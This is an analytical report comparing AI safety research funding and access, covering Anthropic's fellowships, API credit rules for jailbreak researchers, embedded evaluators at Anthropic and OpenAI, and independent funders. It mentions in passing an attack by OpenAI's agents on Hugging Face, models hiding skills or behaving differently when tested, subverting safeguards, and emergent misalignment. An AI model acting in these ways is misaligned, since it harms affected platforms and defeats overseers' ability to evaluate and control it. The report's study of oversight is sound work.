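| January 2026 | Over 80% in "previous cohorts" produced papers | Over 40% received an offer |
| Mid-2026 | Over 80% in one earlier cohort produced papers | 25–50% received an offer |
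| Autumn 2026 | Over 65% of fellows have published work | Over 35% joined to work on AI safety |

The 80% figure almost certainly describes only the first cohort. Anthropic used it for that cohort when recruiting for 2026, and Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* does the same. If the cohort was as small as planned, "over 80%" means at least 9 people out of 10, or 13 out of 15, so one or two unfinished papers would have changed the figure a lot.

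The later figure of 65% covers a much larger group, and amounts to at least 130 people if it includes all 200 fellows. The fall may not mean that fellows have become less productive, because some may have finished too recently to publish and the program is now two months shorter than the pilot. The two figures also count different things, since "published work" could include a tool or a blog post as well as a paper.

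The hiring figures have similar problems. Around the turn of the year, Anthropic used "over 40%" both for fellows who joined and for fellows who received an offer, which can only be right if nearly everyone who received an offer accepted. The most recent rate is lower, at 35%, but for 200 people it implies 70 hires, several times the size of the entire pilot.

### The expansion of 2026

Early in 2026, Anthropic recruited fellows only for safety and security. Later that year, citing the program's success, it expanded the program "across teams" and divided it into five workstreams: AI safety, AI security, machine learning systems and performance, reinforcement learning, and economics and societal impacts. By September, USC Viterbi (2026), advertising the program to its engineering students, listed the last workstream as the Anthropic Institute's track for economics and policy.

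The reinforcement learning workstream is the furthest from the original program. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training strengthens the behavior that earned high scores. A task and its scoring together are called an environment. Anthropic suggests building environments that improve Claude's capabilities in fields the fellows know well, improving training data, studying generalization, or developing better algorithms. One of the five suggested projects, building environments for safety-related tasks, is explicitly about safety.

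Anthropic also rewrote its description of the program:

| | Before the expansion | After the expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To "accelerate AI safety research and foster research talent" | To "foster AI research and engineering talent" |
| Motivation it looks for | Reducing catastrophic risks from advanced AI | Making AI safe and beneficial for society |
| Career it has in mind | Empirical AI safety research | Empirical AI research |

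Anthropic was still using the older statement of purpose when it began recruiting for the July 2026 cohort, so the change came quickly.

Anthropic itself calls some of the new projects "capabilities-focused". Capability work makes models more powerful instead of safer. Constellation provides program support for safety and security fellows, while Anthropic supports the capability fellows directly and is working on separate applications for the two groups. For now, both groups use the same form, and Anthropic considers candidates for all five workstreams by default, though it asks which ones they prefer.

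The division isn't always clear. Anthropic says its Alignment team builds environments and datasets to train Claude to be helpful, honest and harmless, so a fellow who learns to build environments could use the skill for either purpose. But an environment that makes Claude better at, say, structural engineering has no obvious safety benefit.

### Philosophers and professors

Anthropic added two better-paid programs for more senior people in late 2026. In October, it invited applications for a Conceptual Reasoning Fellowship, and Crawford's *Conceptual Research Fellowships at Anthropic* (2026) shared the invitation on a blog about legal academia. The Residency followed around the start of November, when cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) listed it as a recent addition.

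| | Fellows Program | Conceptual Reasoning Fellowship | Residency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay at a yearly rate | About $200,000 | $300,000–$500,000 | $350,000–$500,000 |
| Length | Four months | Four months | Six weeks, three months or six months |
| Background | Fluent in Python; no PhD needed | PhD or equivalent research experience in philosophy, cognitive science, economics, policy or law | Senior record in a technical field; no machine learning needed |
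| Main work | An empirical project with a public result | Testing, improving and using Claude in one's own field | Research problems outlined by Anthropic |

Anthropic's *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* describes questions that have no single checkable answer, where good judgment takes experts years to develop. Fellows will identify important problems in their fields, use Claude to make progress on them, and turn their expertise into evaluations and reinforcement learning environments. For example, a philosopher might write hard ethical cases, and an economist might write modeling problems with known answers. The first fellows will work from January 12 to May 8, 2027, for $100,000 to $167,000.

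This could help with safety. Anthropic recommends that outside researchers study how to supervise a model on questions where even experts disagree, and it counts AI safety among the fields where Claude needs better judgment. If AI systems are to do alignment research, as the Superalignment team planned, they will need to reason well about questions whose answers nobody can easily check.

But the same training would make Claude more valuable to law firms, consultants and governments, and Anthropic says fellows will "evaluate, improve, and apply Claude's capabilities". Unlike the Fellows Program, which aims for public results, the Conceptual Reasoning fellowship doesn't include publishing among a fellow's duties. On balance, the fellowship looks more like product development with a possible benefit for safety than safety research with a possible benefit for the product.

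The Residency is closer to the original program. Anthropic names the heads of its Alignment Science, Alignment Training and Alignment Stress-Testing teams as possible mentors, and gives residents a computing budget, time for self-study and regular meetings with a mentor. It hopes the program will prepare them for full-time AI research, at Anthropic or elsewhere. It argues that as models improve, a researcher's judgment about which questions to pursue matters more. Yet residents start with problems that Anthropic has outlined, so Anthropic will benefit less from their judgment than it could, at least at first.

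Pay seems to depend on seniority rather than subject, so it is no sign that Anthropic values capability work more highly than safety. Reinforcement learning fellows get the same $3,850 a week as safety fellows, and senior people working on alignment can earn as much as philosophers who test Claude.

Anthropic hasn't published the number of places in each workstream, which would be better evidence. If most fellows still work on safety and security, the program has kept its original agenda and the capability projects are a small addition. But two-fifths of the fellows are now in reinforcement learning or in machine learning systems and performance if the five workstreams are equal in size.

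## What do the terms of model access let outsiders study?

Anthropic fellows work alongside the company's researchers, but most people who study Claude or ChatGPT from outside have only an account, which is subject to terms of access. Those terms can rule out a project even when its subject is one of the company's priorities.

### Four levels of access

Suppose a chatbot gives only vague answers about how to grow a dangerous virus, and a researcher wants to know why.

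A researcher with an ordinary account can *query* the model, which means sending it prompts and counting how often it gives a useful answer. If it never does, the model may lack the knowledge or may have learned to withhold it, and the researcher can't reliably tell which by querying.

*Fine-tuning* means training a finished model further on new examples. If a little fine-tuning brings out dangerous knowledge, the model probably already had it. Thinking Machines Lab recommends this kind of test because it separates abilities a model lacks from those that are "merely suppressed and easily re-elicited".

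A model's *weights* are the numbers it learned in training. Researchers who have them can run the model on their own computers, watch its internal activity while it answers, and change parts of it. For example, they might find that the model recalls the right facts internally before something blocks the answer.

Even with the weights, the researcher can't tell how the model came to behave this way. Its developer may have removed virology papers from the training text, or later taught the model to refuse. To find out, the researcher needs *nonpublic models and internal data*, such as versions saved during training, the training data and the company's monitoring records.

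| Level of access | Research it makes possible | Where outsiders get it |
|---|---|---|
| Querying a released model | Jailbreaks, dangerous-capability evaluations, uplift studies | Credits from Anthropic and OpenAI, or an ordinary paid account |
| Fine-tuning a model | Model organisms; tests of whether safeguards survive further training | Thinking Machines Lab's credits, among other services |
| Inspecting the weights | Interpretability, unlearning | Open-weight models, which anyone can download |
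| Seeing nonpublic models and internal data | How misbehavior arises in training; risks from AI that a company uses internally | A few evaluators that companies select |

Someone who downloads an open-weight model can examine it far more closely than most outsiders can examine Claude. But they may learn nothing about how its developer trained or monitored it, so open-weight models are no substitute for internal access.

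Many company-funded programs only let researchers query models. The AI Safety Fund at first paid only for research on deployed models, and OpenAI's fellows get credits but can't use the company's internal systems.

### Anthropic's safety credits, rule by rule

Anthropic's program rules don't list which high-priority topics qualify, so applicants have to guess. Their best guide is probably the research directions Anthropic recommends to outsiders. In an earlier version of the program, Anthropic took applications by email, asked for two or three sentences about the research plan and links to past alignment work, and promised to respond within a few business days.

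The usual $1,000 award pays for many short questions but far fewer runs of an AI agent. Suppose one agent run on a long task costs $5. The award then pays for 200 runs. If the agent misbehaves in 1% of runs, the researcher should expect to see this twice, and has a 13% chance (0.99²⁰⁰) of never seeing it. Anthropic approves larger awards only in "rare special cases".

The credits work only on Anthropic's standard models. Anthropic reserves nonpublic models for a very limited number of partners that test them before release. It also doesn't offer fine-tuning through its own API, and the credits don't cover the preview version of fine-tuning on Bedrock, an Amazon cloud service. Researchers therefore can't use the credits to turn Claude into a model organism, although Anthropic offers that kind of project to its fellows.

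Researchers who receive credits must still follow Anthropic's usage policy. This is awkward for people who study jailbreaks, because Anthropic's enforcement team acts when an organization's prompts break the rules too often, whatever the reason. Anthropic also advises large research programs to share one account, so action against one jailbreak researcher could interrupt everyone else's work.

Anthropic offers two ways around this problem. Someone who already works closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that employee to seek an exemption, and if the company approves, it labels the account as exempt. Others can apply to its Model Safety Bug Bounty Program, which rewards research on jailbreaks.

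The first route makes some sense, since an employee can vouch that the research is real. But permission to attack Claude at scale then depends partly on knowing someone at Anthropic, and a researcher who needs an employee's help has a reason not to embarrass the company. The bug bounty doesn't require a contact on staff, but it probably suits people looking for a single serious flaw better than those comparing how often thousands of attacks succeed on different companies' models.

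Anthropic gives no credits in countries where it doesn't officially offer Claude. This probably reflects the law and its sales policy more than any view about research.

Anthropic can reject an application for any reason and doesn't notify unsuccessful applicants, who have to infer the result when they hear nothing after the monthly review. With so many applications, individual explanations would take a lot of staff time, but the practice keeps outsiders from learning which serious safety proposals Anthropic turned down.

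### How OpenAI's credits compare

OpenAI's Researcher Access Program is similar in size and gives the same basic level of access.

| | Anthropic's safety credits | OpenAI's credits |
|---|---|---|
| Award | Usually $1,000 | Up to $1,000 |
| Models | Standard models only | Publicly available models only |
| Usage policy | Applies, with possible exemptions for close collaborators of staff | Applies, with an appeal after a warning or suspension |
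| Location | Countries where Claude is available | Countries where OpenAI's API is available |
| Review | Monthly | Every three months |
| Rejected applicants | No reply | An email after the review |

OpenAI is slower, giving accepted applicants their credits four to six weeks after a quarterly review, so someone who just misses a review could wait more than four months. It is also more open about how it judges applications. It says it considers whether a proposal fits the program's priorities and whether the applicant and institution are genuine. It particularly wants to help researchers with little money.

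Neither company gives jailbreak researchers much protection from suspension. OpenAI lets researchers appeal suspensions they think are mistaken, but by then they may have lost weeks of work. Anthropic grants exemptions in advance, but only to people with the right contacts.

OpenAI has published two different topic lists for the program. The one on its grants portal includes how its models work "mechanistically" and what concepts they use. Credits are poorly suited to studying these topics because they don't let researchers look inside the models.

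OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program application* leaves out interpretability and robustness. It adds economic impacts, generalization, human-AI interaction, and models that combine text with images or sound. Some of the added questions, such as how to make AI easier to use or better at captioning, could help OpenAI's products at least as much as its safety work. The application page may be newer than the portal, since its estimate of four to six weeks for delivering credits matches OpenAI's current FAQ and the portal's doesn't. If so, OpenAI has shifted the credits toward subjects that outsiders can study by querying models, and somewhat away from safety.

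### Larger credits for science

Anthropic gives much larger awards through its AI for Science program, which focuses on biology and the life sciences. According to its help page, Anthropic offers up to $20,000 in credits for six months, 20 times the usual safety award. The program's official rules, which Anthropic last updated on February 18, 2026, include no maximum or time limit, so the help page is the only source for both figures.

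The level of access is the same. Scientists get only public models, with no fine-tuning or exemption from the usage policy, and they must belong to a research institution. Anthropic also checks every proposal for biosecurity risks.

It would be easy to conclude that Anthropic values biology 20 times as much as safety, but several things count against this:

- $20,000 is a maximum, while $1,000 is the usual safety award, so a typical science award may be much smaller.
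- Without the number of awards in each program, it's impossible to compare the totals.
- Anthropic supports safety through other programs, including the $60,000 it budgets for each fellow's computing.
- Scientists give Anthropic something in return. Under the official rules, it gets a perpetual license to train models on everything they send to Claude and everything Claude sends back. They also take part in surveys and interviews, and Anthropic may use their names and photographs in advertising.

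The last point makes the science credits look partly like a purchase of data. Records of biologists working through real problems would probably help Anthropic improve Claude, and biology laboratories are also potential customers. Anthropic's published rules for the safety credits don't include a similar license.

The gap suggests that Anthropic will spend more on an outsider's own idea in biology than it usually will on one in safety. With $20,000, the researcher studying a misbehaving agent could afford 4,000 runs and expect about 40 failures, which might be enough to work out what the failures had in common.

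### Credits for changing a model

Thinking Machines Lab offers safety researchers more computing and deeper access. Its August 2026 grants of up to $50,000 pay for fine-tuning open-weight models. The company had recently released the weights of two of its own models, Inkling and Inkling-Small.

Most of the research directions that Thinking Machines Lab suggests would be difficult or impossible to pursue by only querying a model. One is to fine-tune a model on defensive cybersecurity skills, such as finding and fixing weak points, and then measure how much it improves at both defense and attack. If defense improves much more, developers might be able to release models that help defenders without helping attackers equally. The researcher would also have to check that the model wasn't hiding its attacking skills during the test.

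Another direction is tamper resistance, in which a researcher trains safeguards into a model and then tries to remove them with further training. The safeguards need to survive kinds of attack that the researcher didn't use while building them. Thinking Machines also welcomes proofs that such protection has limits, which would be useful but unwelcome to a company that releases its model weights openly.

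The company is also interested in emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task changes a model's behavior well beyond that task. In the best-known example, models trained to write insecure code also gave hostile answers to unrelated questions. Thinking Machines wants to know whether ordinary customers could cause something like this by accident.

These questions matter for open-weight models in general and for Thinking Machines' own business. The company sells fine-tuning and releases models that anyone can modify, so it needs to know what can go wrong when people modify them. Anthropic and OpenAI could learn from the same research, but their credit programs don't fund it on their best models.

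### The proposal for a safe harbor

Researchers have long complained that usage policies conflict with jailbreak research. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, March 2024) asked AI companies to promise a legal and a technical safe harbor. Under the legal one, a company wouldn't sue people for good-faith safety research that followed its rules for reporting flaws. The technical one would protect the same people from losing their accounts. More than 100 researchers signed an open letter supporting the idea.

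A company might reasonably worry that criminals would pose as researchers. Longpre and colleagues suggested letting a trusted outside body, such as a university, vet people in advance, or giving suspended researchers a fair and independent appeal. Outside vetting would also stop companies from choosing their own critics, which was the main objection to relying on their access programs.

Companies have met the request only in part. Anthropic substantially revised its credit program four months after the proposal. Its exemption for close collaborators resembles a technical safe harbor, except that Anthropic decides who qualifies. OpenAI handles appeals itself. Neither company's published credit rules include a promise not to sue or a general protection from suspension.

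In October 2024, the US Copyright Office rejected a request to exempt AI safety research from the law against breaking digital locks. It concluded that the researchers' problems came mostly from companies' control over their own platforms, which an exemption wouldn't change. HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, published a standard AI safe harbor in January 2026, but it protects researchers only when a company chooses to adopt it.

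### METR inside Anthropic

Companies have long let a few outsiders test models before release. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early model versions since GPT-4. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI went further and invited evaluators into their offices.

Apollo Research had argued for this in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It reasoned that testing a nearly finished model is too late, because some of the worst risks could arise while a company is still using the model internally. It cited the 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That attack arose much earlier in development. Tests of a finished model also can't show whether a company's monitoring works, and models may notice that they are being tested.

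Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, desks and access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions within categories set in advance, and it decides what falls into them.

These terms improve on METR's earlier ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have blocked its publication, but redacted nothing.

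Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's first large assessment, which ran from August 12 to October 29 with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR's staff held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on computing, staffing, AI use and test scores. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, and guessed that AI's help with research caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

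Outsiders can't fully check that conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That reason is plausible, since details of how to improve models faster could increase the danger METR was studying. For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any nonpublic information, not just information in agreed categories.

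Anthropic had more power under the older terms but removed nothing, while the newer work led to heavy redactions. The most likely explanation is that METR saw much more sensitive material the second time. The amount a company redacts is therefore a poor measure of its openness unless readers also know how much it showed the evaluators.

METR was free to report its main conclusions and say where they depended on missing evidence. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on a private version of the report, agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of mid-July were low. But METR also disagreed publicly with Anthropic, saying the models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Making that judgment required more access than a researcher with $1,000 in credits would have.

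#### Is METR independent enough?

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued in September that METR was too small and too closely tied to Anthropic, and that Anthropic could withdraw METR's authority at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees. It works out of Constellation, a center that also screens Anthropic's fellows and hosts some of OpenAI's.

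Anthropic compares METR's role to that of bank examiners who work inside the banks they oversee. The comparison is a weak answer to Gyges's point about authority, because a bank can't dismiss its examiners. The complaint about independence is weaker now that METR has published an unwelcome finding, though one disagreement doesn't prove that METR would report something far more damaging.

METR's funding gives it some protection because, according to *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, it accepts no payment for its assessments, only access and free use of models. Anthropic does pay another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. When Anthropic announced the arrangement, it acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Anthropic also says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company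 they evaluate or depend on it financially.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that researchers have no settled way to measure whether powerful AI might escape human control, so an evaluator can't just check a company's claims against a standard. Other people need to see the evidence and argue about it, even if evaluators become more independent. If Cotra is right, the redactions do more harm than they would in banking, where examiners can apply established rules.

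### Four organizations inside OpenAI

OpenAI announced its own embedded assessments on November 16, 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access".

| Organization | Subject | Access or main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' safeguards | Six people for four months; selected unreleased models, training data and monitoring records |
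| Goodfire | What models' internals reveal about problems in training | Interpretability researchers use Goodfire's own platform; findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Saved model versions, records of the model's attempts at tasks, and monitoring records |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests detect problems such as deception | Six weeks; a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally |

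These projects study questions that researchers can't answer with OpenAI's credits. For example, Apollo wants to know whether training rewards models for subverting safeguards (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). To find out, it needs to compare versions of a model from different stages of training, but an outsider with an API account has access only to the last one.

#### What the assessors can publish

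Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not request a removal just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo also said in its announcement, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can reveal the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

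This rule could prevent an offhand remark from becoming a published finding. It also gives OpenAI influence over evidence that employees are best placed to provide, such as accounts of what happened when someone raised a concern.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce staff will read raw chains of thought, the working notes a model writes before it answers, and OpenAI must approve each team member. They accept no payment, though OpenAI covers their computing costs. Transluce can ask for more access and will publish what OpenAI granted or refused.

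Transluce controls its own report, with two restrictions. OpenAI can request redactions of nonpublic information, and Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. The second restriction is especially serious if Apollo is right that some of the worst risks arise before release. The unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody outside the company's management will see them.

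#### The critics and OpenAI's answer

Critics objected mainly that OpenAI had delivered less than Altman promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that the assessors had very narrow assignments and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. None of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance, and they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them.

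Von Arx's concern about employees is practical, because evaluators can only request documents they know exist, and employees can tell them what they have missed.

OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that the company expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to other employees and seek official statements about what they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said OpenAI was giving access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

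The access is much deeper than anything OpenAI gives its fellows, but it isn't what Altman described. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators and the fact that OpenAI invited them voluntarily, but argued that the company appeared to be retreating from Altman's pledge. He also thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's staff.

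Anthropic's arrangement with METR is closer to employee-like access, although the redactions show that METR couldn't publish all the evidence it saw. Anthropic aims to propose by December 15, 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them and protect their independence. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, but they haven't settled its terms.

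## How do the companies' choices differ from those of independent funders?

Independent funders can't give anyone access to a company's unreleased models or monitoring records. They can offer money, time and a fairly free choice of research question. One of them now spends far more on AI safety than any company's external research program does.

### The independent funders

Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic organization formerly called Open Philanthropy, offered about $40 million over five months through *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), with more available if enough good proposals came in. It listed 21 research areas and starred eight as favorites, including experiments on models that only pretend to be aligned, tests of whether monitoring can contain a misaligned AI, and practical uses of interpretability. It marked three others as harder to get funded: AI designs that are easier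 to understand, conceptual work on risk, and new plans for aligning superintelligence.

A ranked list is better evidence of a funder's priorities than an unranked one, since a funder can't star every topic. But Open Philanthropy warned that its choices leaned toward areas its evaluators knew well, and that it did not intend them as a list of the objectively most important problems.

Schmidt Sciences, Eric Schmidt's philanthropic organization, ran a similar funding call in spring 2026. It wanted research on why models learn goals that fail in new conditions, on better tests and remedies, and on overseeing AI with superhuman abilities. It offered up to $1 million in one tier and $1 million to $5 million or more in another, and said it was most interested in the larger projects.

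The third is the UK-run Alignment Project. UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and funded 60. If those 60 shared the full £27 million, the average award was £450,000, or about $600,000, three times the average Fast Grant. The winners are in only eight countries, according to Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026).

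UK AISI said in February 2026 that applications for a second round would open that summer. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* described a similar program in 2026 as unlikely, without giving a reason, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. Independence from a company therefore doesn't guarantee that a program will last. OpenAI had also hoped to continue its student fellowships beyond 2024 and apparently didn't.

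According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to AI safety, security and the growth of the field in 2024, $351 million in 2025, and $352 million in August 2026 alone. It was on track to pass $1 billion for the year. OpenAI's Fast Grants and the AI Safety Fund together come to $22 million, about 2% of that $1 billion. Coefficient Giving's total also includes non-research spending, such as training programs, but no reasonable adjustment for this would close the gap.

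### The Resolution grant

Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant went to Resolution, a nonprofit that was about a month old. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) dates the announcement to the second week of July. Geoffrey Irving, who was UK AISI's chief scientist when the Alignment Project began, leads Resolution.

Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* explains that $108 million is a base grant and the other $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing power the group needs. Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation.

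Resolution plans to combine mathematical theory with careful experiments, and to have AI models do part of the theoretical work. It argues that current models can now make substantial progress on theory, and that theory offers more ways to check an answer than experiments that aim to raise a score. A reader can check a proof line by line, whereas a good test result may only mean that the test was easy. Resolution would also consider evidence that alignment is hard to be a useful result.

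This is quite close to the Superalignment team's plan to automate alignment research. Two years after OpenAI dissolved that team, a philanthropy is paying for a more theoretical version of the plan, with a budget 16 times that of the Fast Grants.

Coefficient Giving didn't choose Resolution through an open competition, so nobody outside the organization knows which alternatives it passed over. But $160 million is a large grant even for this funder, which says that its scarcest resource is staff time and that it turns down good proposals to concentrate on its most important bets. The grant is therefore much better evidence of a priority than $10 million from a company for which that is a tiny expense.

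### The topics side by side

The table below compares eight programs by their published topics and by projects that can be traced to them. The codes are:

- **F** (funds): at least one known project under the program concerns the area.
- **N** (names): the sponsor lists the area, but no project in it is easy to trace to the program.
- **X** (excludes): the sponsor rules out the area or a large part of it.
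- **–** (doesn't mention): none of the above.

The table leaves out API credits and OpenAI's calls for proposals on single subjects. It counts weak-to-strong generalization as scalable oversight and groups AI control with robustness. It counts OpenAI's "agentic oversight" only under agents. OpenAI doesn't define its "ethics" topic, so counting it as a societal effect is generous.

| Program | Interpretability | Scalable oversight | Robustness and control | Biological or cyber misuse | Agents and multi-agent systems | Theory | Open-weight safeguards | AI welfare | Societal effects |
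|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Fast Grants, 2023 | F | F | N | – | – | F | – | – | – |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship, 2026 | – | – | N | N | N | – | – | – | N |
| Anthropic Fellows Program, 2026 | F | N | F | F | F | – | – | N | N |
| AI Safety Fund, 2024–2025 | – | F | F | F | F | – | N | – | N |
| Multi-agent call, 2026 (mixed sponsors) | X | N | N | – | N | N | – | – | X |
| Alignment Project, 2025–2026 | N | F | N | – | F | F | – | – | – |
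| Coefficient Giving technical call, 2025 | N | N | N | N | N | N | – | – | – |
| Schmidt Sciences call, 2026 | X | N | N | X | N | N | – | – | X |

The Schmidt Sciences row shows how the coding works. *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (Schmidt Sciences, 2026) excludes projects that are only about interpretability, so that cell is an X. It asks how weaker supervisors can oversee stronger models, how to control models that behave differently when watched, and what goes wrong when agents interact, so the cells for oversight, for robustness and control, and for agents are each an N. It also asks which theoretical predictions about learning hold up in practice, which adds another N.

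Schmidt Sciences won't fund weapons evaluations that require security clearance or dangerous materials, so misuse gets an X. This is slightly harsh, because other misuse research might qualify. Societal effects also get an X because Schmidt Sciences excludes policy, watermarking and most fairness research. It doesn't mention open-weight safeguards or AI welfare.

The difference between an F and an N shouldn't carry much weight, because it depends on what funders publish. For example, Coefficient Giving has certainly funded interpretability, but its recent announcements don't link individual grants to the 2025 call.

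Companies and independent funders share several priorities. Every sponsor in the table names robustness or control, and nearly all name scalable oversight and agents. They differ most on theory, which all three independent funders support. The only company program that clearly supported it was OpenAI's in 2023.

Three of the four company programs cover misuse, compared with one of the three independent ones, but this gap mostly disappears when the funders' other programs are counted. Coefficient Giving's technical call mentions misuse as a reason to remove knowledge of virology or cyberattacks from models. Coefficient Giving also ran a separate biosecurity call in 2026 because it worries that AI could make biological weapons easier to build, and it had made more than $150 million in biosecurity grants that year by the time it published its update. UK AISI's *Grants* describes a Challenge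 Fund that pays £50,000 to £200,000 for research on topics including cyberattacks and misuse.

The same goes for societal effects. UK AISI has made 20 grants of up to £200,000 each to protect systems such as hospitals, financial markets and transportation from AI failures (UK AISI, *Strengthening AI resilience*). Coefficient Giving expected to spend $10–30 million on research into how AI will affect health and wellbeing, particularly in poorer countries (Arizona State University, *Funding Opportunity*, 2026). That is at least five times the budget of OpenAI's mental health grants. Schmidt Sciences left interpretability out of its main call because the subject had its own program, with awards of $300,000 to $1 million (*Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)*, 2026).

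Several of the dashes and X's therefore show how a funder divides up its work, with no bearing on what it cares about.

AI welfare is probably the most speculative subject in the table, yet the only sponsor that names it is a company. Among the independent funders, Open Philanthropy came closest when it asked whether models have stable preferences, but it wanted to know how models would behave, not whether they deserve moral consideration.

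### Eligibility, money and freedom

Independent funders are about as open to newcomers as OpenAI was in 2023. Open Philanthropy encouraged people who had "barely thought about" its topics to apply, and its initial application asked for only 300 words. Schmidt Sciences accepts individuals and research institutions from anywhere in the world, but it prefers collaborations between several labs. It also caps indirect costs, the share of a grant that pays for a university's buildings and administration, at 10%. Many American universities charge far more, so some professors may have trouble getting permission to apply. Anthropic's fellowship has different barriers, such as requiring the right to work in one of three countries.

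Independent funders make larger and longer awards. Open Philanthropy offered $50,000 to $5 million, and its grants for single projects typically lasted six months to two years. Schmidt Sciences funds projects for one to three years. Company fellowships last four or five months, and the AI Safety Fund allowed a year at most. This difference in length could by itself explain much of the difference in their support for theory. A mathematician who needs two years to find out whether an idea works can't do much with a five-month fellowship.

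How freely researchers can choose their question depends more on the type of support than on the sponsor. Applicants to Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Alignment Project write their own proposals, but so did applicants to OpenAI's Fast Grants and the AI Safety Fund. Independent funders also steer applicants, whether by starring some topics on a list or by helping a shortlisted team rewrite its plan. Anthropic's fellows have less freedom because they choose among ideas that mentors pitch. The companies' choices have moved away from those of independent funders partly because OpenAI replaced an open grant competition with a mentored fellowship.

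The terms differ most clearly in their support for new organizations. Open Philanthropy invited people to apply for money to start a research institute, a new team inside an existing one, or a professor's first lab. Coefficient Giving has since launched Project Tailwind to find founders for ambitious safety organizations, and it suggests that many employees of frontier AI companies could do more good by starting their own projects. None of the company programs offers anything similar, and Anthropic's fellowship tends to move people into a frontier company instead.

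### What independents fund and companies rarely do

Besides Resolution, Coefficient Giving's list includes a new institute to encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, who has won the Fields Medal, mathematics' best-known prize, set up the institute. The approval came 12 days after the first conversation. A company has little reason to make such a grant, because the institute may take years to produce anything, its results will help every competitor equally, and it may hire people the company wants for itself.

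Independent funders also pay for alternatives to what companies sell. One Alignment Project grant helps LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, develop what it calls Scientist AI, in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, meaning it shouldn't pursue goals of its own. A separate component tracks where web information came from and how far to trust it.

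This project concerns an alternative to the agents that frontier AI companies increasingly sell, so it would be odd for one of them to choose it for its own program. Yet Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI all contribute to the fund that chose it, so companies will evidently help pay for such work when somebody else picks it.

Two more Alignment Project grants fund theoretical research. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford study optimizers, the procedures that adjust a model's internal numbers during training. Many settings of those numbers can perform equally well in training, and it is hard to predict which one an ordinary optimizer will reach. Silverstein helped develop an optimizer whose behavior follows a known probability distribution. If it works on large models, developers might use it to steer training away from solutions that perform well in training but behave badly later.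 Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT use the economics of incentives and information to study, among other things, what an AI system should remember and deliberately forget.

Lack of commercial interest is only part of the explanation, since a company could eventually profit from a more predictable optimizer. The work is also far removed from any model on the market.

Independent funders also support groups that watch the companies. Coefficient Giving's staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, whose chief scientist helped investigate the Hugging Face attack by OpenAI's agents. Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, is getting $68 million over three years. Companies give some evaluators access, but those groups have good reasons to refuse company money, as METR does for its assessments, so philanthropies usually pay their salaries.

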